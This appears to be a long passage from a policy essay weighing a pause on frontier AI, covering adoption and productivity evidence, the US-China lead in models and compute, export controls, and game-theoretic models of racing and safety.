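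The J-curve effect can be large. After adjusting for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures. But it is easy to invoke the J-curve too soon. During the dip, a technology that will pay off looks the same in the accounts as one that never will, so AI's weak effect on national productivity so far cannot show whether AI will pay off.

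### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI around the end of 2029.

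Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from recent surveys that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with fewer than five. Use varies as much by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in May the share was about 40 percent in the information sector and 14 percent in retail. The long-run trend is hard to follow because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025. In October 2026, after an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which may again make results harder to compare over time.

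Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count something else. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census data with a McKinsey survey and with payment records from the financial company Ramp.

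| What counts as adoption | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm used AI in the past two weeks | September to October 2026 | 24.6 percent | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 percent | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Person uses generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41 percent | Allen |
| Business in Ramp's records paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9 percent | Benaich |
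| Executive says the firm uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69 percent | Yotzov and colleagues |
| McKinsey respondent reports regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90 percent | Benaich |

The Census figure is the best guide to American firms as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as more than half of all businesses, but that result covers only the companies in Ramp's data. Most of McKinsey's respondents don't work at small firms, and over a third work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

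AI use is also limited. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but the average is only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. If they are right, much of the near-term gain will come from firms making more use of models they can already buy.

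### What happens to people's work

The most thorough evidence from ordinary workplaces comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI affects heavily, from accounting to teaching. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared changes in both for workers who had adopted chatbots and similar workers who had not. By December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

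Chatbot use depended considerably on the employer. About 40 percent of workers had tried chatbots at work when their employers neither encouraged them nor provided tools or training, compared with 93 percent when employers did all three. In the latter group, 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Eighty-five percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, including new ones that the chatbots had created, such as reviewing AI output. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as the early part of a J-curve.

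That reading is plausible, but pay and hours don't measure output. An employer could get more work from the same staff without paying them more, and the company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022, too early to show whether this happened. Their results also concern chatbots and predate agents that can do long tasks alone.

Experiments on software developers measure the speed of work directly. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent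 less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour made refusing easier. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates the speedup at 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

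The change among the returning developers bears directly on premise 2. If stronger models caused it, a freeze in early 2025 would have left them slower with AI than without it. The freeze would have made little difference to their speed if they had improved by learning to use the tools. METR's data cannot separate the two explanations, because the developers had both better tools and more practice.

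Completing tasks faster also does not guarantee a proportional increase in finished work. Long's *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy* cites one study in which developers with AI completed about 26 percent more tasks and another in which AI raised code contributions to whole projects by 5.9 percent. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect a smaller gain for whole projects if people still have to review and combine the code.

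### Cheaper versions of the same model

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

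All three causes could keep lowering prices during a freeze, provided the rules let companies train smaller models that match existing ones without surpassing them. Prices would fall more slowly over time, however. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new capability falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At that lower rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $21 in a year and less than $5 in two. Today's most expensive agents could then become affordable for small firms and poorer countries without any advance at the frontier.

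Cheap models help most where the model is the main expense. If a task costs $10 in computing and $90 in an employee's time to check the result, a 13-fold drop in the price of AI lowers the total from $100 to about $91. A more reliable model, which needs less checking, could save far more.

### Is adoption the better target?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from lags of this kind that the limited speed at which people, organizations and institutions can change sets the pace of AI's economic effects, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If so, policy on adoption may matter more for growth than speed at the frontier. They favor worker training, open government data and laws that remove barriers to using a technology, such as the 2000 American law that gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten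 ones. They do not advocate a pause, and they think restricting access to AI would concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

Some opponents of a pause make a similar argument. Long argues that America's greatest risk is underusing AI. The United States ranked 24th in AI use in 2025, with 28.3 percent of working-age people using it regularly, while South Korea went from 25.9 to 30.7 percent in half a year. Long adds that countries where more firms use AI have higher output per hour. That correlation is weak evidence that AI causes the higher output, since rich countries adopt most technologies earlier. But if underuse is the main problem, it could be solved even if frontier development were paused, so Long's evidence is a better argument for subsidizing adoption than for opposing a pause.

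The best reply is that a stronger model removes some of the barriers to adoption itself. A chatbot needs someone to paste in the right documents and copy its answer into the next program, whereas an agent that can find the documents and operate the old software requires much less reorganization. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument about a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could bring in much like a new employee. If he is right, firms that spend years fitting today's models into their operations are doing work that a better model would soon make unnecessary. Epoch AI argues more broadly that what AI can do now is a poor guide to its eventual economic effect.

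Current models lack abilities that many jobs require. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two best on its capability index, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Better instructions and software might close part of that gap during a freeze, but they seem unlikely to close all of it.

The largest growth forecasts require both more capable AI and wider adoption. Anthropic's economists have published three scenarios for 2030 that depend on how fast capabilities improve, how fast they spread and how much productivity they add, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the scenario where adoption lags behind capability, GDP is 8.3 percent higher than without AI, according to i-SCOOP. In the extreme scenario it is 32.4 percent higher, but that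 probably requires self-improving AI and extraordinarily fast adoption by firms. Either a freeze on frontier development or slow adoption would rule out the extreme scenario.

A pause could also reduce investment, including investment that helps existing AI spread. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and investors fund such spending partly because they expect better models. Epoch AI has found that open models small enough to run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, and infers that a company could hardly keep its market advantage if its models stopped improving. In a freeze, the leading laboratories' profits would shrink as free models caught up. Lower investment would matter most in economic models such as Epoch's GATE, where explosive growth depends on enormous spending. Epoch AI reports that GATE's ideal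 AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project.

However, lower profits for laboratories would mean lower prices for their customers, and a freeze would remove one reason to postpone adoption. A firm that rebuilds its procedures around this year's model may have to do it again next year. The investment would be safer if the firm knew that the model would stay the best available for some time. No published estimate compares these effects, so the claim that a pause would leave adoption short of money remains a guess.

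### Stopping AI and stopping technology

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, gives the most sweeping version of premise 2. Supporters of a pause often say they welcome technology in general, with AI as the only exception. Barnett replies that this exception will keep growing. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor would raise growth about tenfold, and AI would then account for nearly all technological progress. Halting AI would amount to halting technology, much as pausing electricity in 1880 would have held back most of the inventions that later depended on it.

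One commenter replied that economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year if AI's intelligence stayed at its 2027 level, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. The commenter also expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labor by 2030, even with a pause. Both forecasts look too optimistic. The first exceeds even Anthropic's estimate for universal adoption, and the second leaves about three years to build and install a very large number of machines.

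The analogy with electricity depends on which year of electrification AI is compared to. In 1880 hardly anyone could buy electric power, so a pause would have prevented almost everything that followed. By 1900 there were working generators and motors, and a freeze on their capabilities would still have allowed power to get cheaper and factories to be redesigned. For writing, programming and customer service, AI is probably closer to electricity in 1900. For housework, nursing and independent scientific research, it is closer to electricity in 1880, so Barnett's argument is stronger for those tasks.

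The effects of the pause also depend on how a government enforces it. A rule against training stronger general-purpose models would leave robot makers free to adapt existing ones. A limit on the supply of chips would raise robot makers' costs, because developers train robots partly in computer simulations, and would leave less computing power for firms just beginning to use AI.

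## What a national lead in AI is and what it is worth

A country can lead in the capability of its best models, in compute, in how widely its economy uses AI, or in military applications, and it may be ahead in one and behind in another. In Premise 4, however, American leadership in AI is a single thing that the United States either has or loses.

| Kind of lead | Usual measure | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
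| Model capability | Months until a rival matches the same test scores | United States, by about half a year |
| Compute | Number of AI chips, adjusted for speed | United States, by roughly six to nine times |
| Use across the economy | Share of people or firms using AI | Disputed |
| Military application | No public measure | Unclear |

### Months of model capability

Analysts measure a lead in months by counting how long a Chinese model takes to match a score that an American model has reached. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

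The index is too imprecise to measure differences of a month or two. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored 144.6, so by this measure DeepSeek had not caught up after seven and a half months. But the confidence intervals run from 144.5 to 148.8 for o3 and from 141.0 to 147.2 for the DeepSeek model, so the two may have been equally good.

Other estimates fall in the same range, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. David Sacks, then a technology investor arguing against regulation, told Moriarty's network in June that the lead was six to nine months, up from the three to six he had given a year earlier. In October Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan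 championed the export controls on chips, which get some of the credit for any lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts three to six months, and a short lead supports the group's view that a safe slowdown needs China's agreement. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These estimates are not independent, since their sources probably look at many of the same public benchmarks.

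Stanford researchers seem to disagree, concluding in an April report that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to Fortune (2026). Both findings can be true, because a small difference in scores may still take months to close. The think tank Brookings considers two countries only months apart to be effectively tied, and thinks their rates of progress matter more.

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Unreleased American models produced several of the proofs of autumn 2026, so the real lead may be longer than the public one. It could also be shorter, since Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their best models too.

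Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States could have a much larger lead, of 12 to 24 months by 2028, if it tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. Distilling means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic does not show a calculation for the number. It would also profit from both policies, because distillation copies its product and the controls hold back its competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves them. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, the head of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

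### Compute and export controls

The usual unit of compute is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak speed by that of an H100. The conversion leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also affect how fast a model trains.

Parrack puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. Rhodium Group, a firm that studies China's economy, starts from a ratio of about 6 to 1 in *Recursive Self-Denial*. It compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including compute they rent abroad.

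Individual sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and chip supplies that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the compute of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts that at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. But the 7 percent figure understates the compute Chinese developers can use. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asia, on American chips they could not legally import into China.

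China's chipmakers cannot legally buy the machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and they cannot yet produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11 percent.

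The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and has changed the rules several times since. Chinese companies have found ways around them. Federal prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting American chips in foreign data centers was legal, because the law covered chip sales but not remote access. The Commerce Department closed that route in November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping.

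Rhodium Group has modeled two possible next policies. Under the looser one, Chinese firms could rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the government would enforce the controls on smuggling and renting and stop licensing sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than China under each.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
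|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, has argued that controls make China self-reliant sooner, though Nvidia would profit from selling there. If he is right, and strict controls cause Chinese chipmaking to expand quickly while loose ones keep it slow, the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy, according to Rhodium Group's numbers. Strict controls would then have widened the gap in 2027 but not in 2030. The 2027 gap matters most to people who expect AI to be improving itself by then.

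Anthropic replies that China's main programs to build its own chip industry began years before the controls, so Beijing would pursue self-reliance with or without them. Chip sales also take effect quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

A ninefold advantage in compute might seem to promise more than a seven-month lead in models. The AI Futures Project explains part of the difference by how each country divides its chips. When it wrote, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and no company trains a model on a whole country's supply. China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips in a single project. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese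 counterpart, and that this makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. (That is close to the square root of 3.5, because experiments run side by side teach less than the same number run in sequence.)

Even so, Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones, although a laboratory that does research almost twice as fast should steadily pull away. The most likely reason is copying, since a follower that can distill or steal a model does not have to repeat the research. Parrack warns that such theft could erase much of the American lead overnight, and that laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a foreign government. Better security might protect the lead in models more than additional chips would.

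### Use in the economy and the military

China's government puts more emphasis on using AI than on having the best model. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan describes the government's aim as spreading AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government, not reaching artificial general intelligence. Brookings describes Chinese industry as competing in several races at once, including those for efficiency and adoption. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* identifies applications as the area where China is most likely to dominate. It describes China's plan as "fast follow", which means copying the leading models and competing on what people do with them.

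China has advantages over the United States in electricity generation and industrial capacity. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Its manufacturing and defense industries are more than twice as large as America's, and it can build over 200 times as many ships. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security and was asking for stricter chip controls, so the testimony does not reflect complacency about China, but it may be meant to cause alarm.

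Fortune reports that American investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion from private investors in China. The comparison omits Chinese state funding, which Anthropic estimates at tens of billions of dollars for AI and chips. No common survey shows which economy uses AI more, and the highest figure for AI use among American firms is more than three times the lowest.

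Military use of AI is even harder to compare, because armies keep it secret. According to Anthropic, China's military is buying commercial models and has used DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claimed in 2025 that the companies developing China's most advanced models had little or no connection to the military. Both could be true if the army adapts models that anyone can download, in which case the companies' distance from the military offers little reassurance.

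Anthropic argues that a government can field a new AI capability in weeks. That is plausible for software that finds security flaws, but drones also have to be made in factories, which a better model does not provide. The United States could therefore lead in military software while China builds more of the machines that run it.

### How a lead could become lasting power

According to AEI, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing that whoever deploys the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. This might happen in four ways, each of which depends on a different kind of lead.

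A national lead in AI could matter through economic scale, because a larger economy can afford more research and more weapons. But if AI raises growth from 2 percent to 4 percent in both countries, and one gets there six months earlier, its economy gains only about 1 percent on its rival's, and the ratio stays the same after that. Even if growth rises to 30 percent, the gain is about 13 percent. An economy that keeps growing at 4 percent while its rival stays at 2 percent gains 47 percent in twenty years, so economic dominance requires something that stops the rival from catching up in growth. A shortage of chips might stop it. Parrack calculates that with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

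A lead of months matters more in cyberwarfare. After Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those flaws to break into American systems before anyone fixed them. The advantage ends once defenders get similar models and fix the flaws, but an attacker who has already broken in may keep access.

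Amodei makes the broader claim that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones (September essay, quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that democracies need competitive weapons but thinks the argument leaves out the steps between a lead and military dominance. Someone making the argument would have to show which capability China had and the United States lacked, and that it worked outside a benchmark, could defeat countermeasures, and would last beyond the next model release. Bauschard would count a cyberattack that American systems could neither detect nor recover from as a serious advantage, but not first place on a leaderboard.

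Supply chains and technical standards are another source of power. Chhabra compares AI with 5G telephone networks, where cheap Chinese equipment crowded out American and allied competitors, and expects the country whose AI systems spread most widely to gain great influence over how other countries develop. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run data centers across poorer countries by offering models that are cheap and good enough, and Beijing gains influence there without ever having the best model.

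A supplier has leverage when customers cannot replace it. ASML has had this leverage in chipmaking equipment for years. China has it in processing rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons require. CSIS's *Tech Edge* (2026) notes that China used this leverage against other countries in 2025. A model that competitors match within seven months gives its owner much less leverage.

The argument for a decisive lead therefore rests mainly on AI that improves itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". If automated research fits ten years of progress into six months, a country that started six months later would face models ten years ahead of its own. But that country would then begin its own rapid improvement, and it would catch up if progress eventually slowed. To make the advantage permanent,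 the leader would have to do something irreversible in those six months, such as disabling the rival's data centers or building defenses against its nuclear missiles.

According to Rhodium Group, the main question in the dispute over export controls is whether AI that builds its own successors would give the front-runner a decisive lead or whether its effects would arrive gradually. There is no historical evidence on this question. The nearest precedent is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949 and did not give the United States control of the Soviet Union. A much more capable AI might offer options that a few atomic bombs did not, but that claim needs its own argument.

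A country that seemed close to such an advantage would also be in danger. *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that if Beijing believed American companies were about to succeed, it might attack data centers or move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A lead is also worth far less to a country that cannot control its own models, and Bauschard adds that nobody should assume a government will still control the AI it built if that AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

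### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the great powers of the industrial age rose by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or computers, through many industries. This took decades, and it depended less on brilliant inventors than on large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put the inventions to use. Ding disputes the common theory that a country gains power by being first, dominating new industries and collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

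His account of the years from 1870 to 1914 shows the difference. The United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power in that period, but if dominance in new industries had decided the outcome, Germany should have become the leading economy. Germany had the best chemists, and by 1913 its companies made roughly 85 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States imported most of its dyes from them.

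Ding's explanation is that American firms made much wider use of machine tools, which cut metal accurately enough to produce interchangeable parts. British engineers had invented many of the early tools, but American manufacturers spread their use from guns to sewing machines, then bicycles, then cars. Colleges that Congress began supporting with land grants in 1862 trained many mechanical engineers. In 1864 the toolmaker William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread that an average machinist could cut, and as it spread, parts from different workshops fitted together. By 1913 Americans produced more per person than the British or the Germans, though Germany still had the most advanced chemistry.

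Ding finds the same pattern in the late 20th century. Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. But the United States spread computers more widely through the rest of its economy and pulled ahead in the 1990s.

These cases are good evidence that a country can become the leading economy without leading in the most advanced science, but weaker evidence of why this happens. The United States also had a huge domestic market, abundant resources and millions of immigrants, and three industrial revolutions are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

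AI may also spread differently from machine tools. The colleges mattered because only trained people could use machine tools, whereas an AI agent could supply much of the necessary skill itself. If so, AI might spread fastest in the country with the best agents, although firms there would still have to reorganize.

In 2023 Ding argued that China was worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, and that observers had therefore overestimated its prospects. So his theory's emphasis on adoption does not simply favor China. If he was right, the American advantage is greater than a seven-month lead in model capability suggests.

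### What each view predicts over decades

People who expect self-improving AI to be decisive predict that what happens over a few years will settle the balance of power for the rest of the century. The ranking of countries in 2050 would depend on which country was ahead when AI research became fully automated, even if it led by only a few months. On this view, losing a small lead at that point would be a disaster, though losing the same lead ten years earlier might hardly matter.

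If compute matters most, the American advantage should last as long as China cannot make or obtain enough chips. It could widen in the next few years and shrink in the 2030s as Chinese factories improve. The country with more chips would have more AI workers even if both countries had equally good models.

Ding's theory predicts slower change. Thirty or forty years from now, the stronger country would be the one that had trained more people to use AI and adopted it in more of its industries, regardless of which laboratory had the best model in 2026. If so, a pause in frontier training would do little damage to national power as long as existing models stayed in use, but a rule against AI agents could do a great deal.

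Bauschard and other skeptics of the race expect leadership to remain divided, so that one country might have the better models and the other the better factories. They think neither could dominate, because each could respond to the other's advances before they became decisive. The record so far fits this view, since the United States has led continuously in models since 2023 without gaining any visible power to dictate terms to China. But that record does not yet include AI that can do research without people, so it does not rule out a decisive lead later.

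## How much of the lead a restriction would give up

The American lead in models is about seven months. A rule that delays development by three days would use up far less of that lead than one that delays it by a year, but opponents of restriction often argue as if any limit would forfeit American leadership.

### Safety rules and a tenfold advantage

In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated how far the main AI safety bills would set the US back in the race with China. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or build biological weapons. Alexander guesses that the tests would cost a company $25 million. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would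 add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for the requirements he expects next, which are outside audits and chips that report their location.

If the United States has ten times China's compute and training becomes 2 percent more expensive, the advantage falls to 10/1.02, or about 9.8. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2 percent increase shortens the lead by between three and six days.

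Export policy affects the American lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in newly installed compute to about 2 to 1. He complains that David Sacks used the race with China as a reason to oppose safety rules while working to loosen the chip controls.

The calculation is convincing for the bills it covers, but it includes only the financial cost of rules, not the delays they cause. A company that had to leave a finished model unused for a month would lose that month however little the tests cost. The costs of small rules can also add up. Alexander considers a case in which he has underestimated the cost by a factor of ten and ten such rules pass. Training would then cost 2.6 times as much, and the advantage would fall to 3.9.

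He also wrote before the pacing proposals of 2026, which are much stricter. Larsen and Dean's compute cap, for example, would cut a company's capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. If a Chinese laboratory kept 64 percent for research, an American one under the cap, with Parrack's 3.5-fold advantage in total compute, would have 3.5 × 19/64, or 1.04, times as much research compute. The cap would remove nearly all of the advantage in research speed. The American laboratory would still start seven months ahead and could serve far more customers, but it could no longer count on widening its lead.

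### When only the leader stops

Estimates of how long a lead would last under a complete halt differ by a factor of two. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up, according to Gan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the nearest Chinese company to need around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt.

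The difference may come from copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower whose monthly progress is

own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

The second term represents methods that spread from the leader, which at first account for 81 percent of the follower's progress. The follower would close a six-month gap in under eight months at its initial speed, but it has less to copy as the gap narrows, so closing it takes 12 months. The leader therefore loses an average of about half a month of lead for each month it halts.

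Gan chose the model's parameters to match the AI Futures Project's one-year figure, so the model explains that figure but doesn't confirm it. The model is more informative about compute. In it, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If that is right, chip controls would provide much of the time that a pause uses up.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. In Gan's simulations with a follower that keeps racing, a risk ceiling and a waiting period both lower the chance that the leader's models cause a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. These rules slow the leader mostly late in the takeoff, when models are very capable and the follower can catch up. Requiring a minimum share of compute for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. A government that regulates alone could therefore increase the total risk even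 if its rule makes its own companies safer.

### Why racers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the incentive to skimp on safety as a game. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

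Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.1, and both know this. With full precautions A scores 0.5, so B could win by setting its safety just below 0.6. A therefore lowers its own safety, B lowers its safety further, and so on until A's safety is 0.4 and its score is 1.1. B could match that score only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain, so at e = 1 it gains nothing by cutting safety further. A wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster, despite its lead in capability.

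In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, which supports Amodei's plan to preserve the American lead and use some of it for safety. The formula also implies that a leader who fears any loss of position will not take that extra care.

What the teams know can matter as much as how they feel about each other. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and a high µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

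| Skill (µ) and enmity (e) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals', because only a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a special reason to take risks. Compared with knowing only its own position, a team's knowing its rival's as well increases the risk in the first two rows but reduces it in the last, where enmity is low and cutting corners easily decides the race.

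The teams in this game choose once and cannot react, which limits what the result implies about inspections. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep developing the technology until they decide to stop for good. When the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Being able to see whether a rival has stopped can therefore make restraint possible, even if knowing the rival's strength encourages risk.

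In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other to stop. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can backfire, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem.

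In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the most capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race and by 10 percent if they keep pace with safety research. Both firms are then better off if both keep pace than if both race, provided that racing carries a constant hazard of disaster above 10 percent a year.

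Even so, racing can remain an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by slowing down alone. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, for example by withholding their best models.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, premise 4 depends on the risk estimate in premise 5. Two governments will probably race if they consider a catastrophe very unlikely, but if they both fear a catastrophe, they may be able to stop each other from racing without a world government.

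Companies may keep racing even when they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that this happens once the number of competitors passes a critical level. Suppose a firm values success at 10 and a disaster at −15, and the chance of disaster is one half whoever builds the AI. Building it has an expected value of −2.5, but staying out while a rival builds it has an expected value of −7.5, so the firm joins in.

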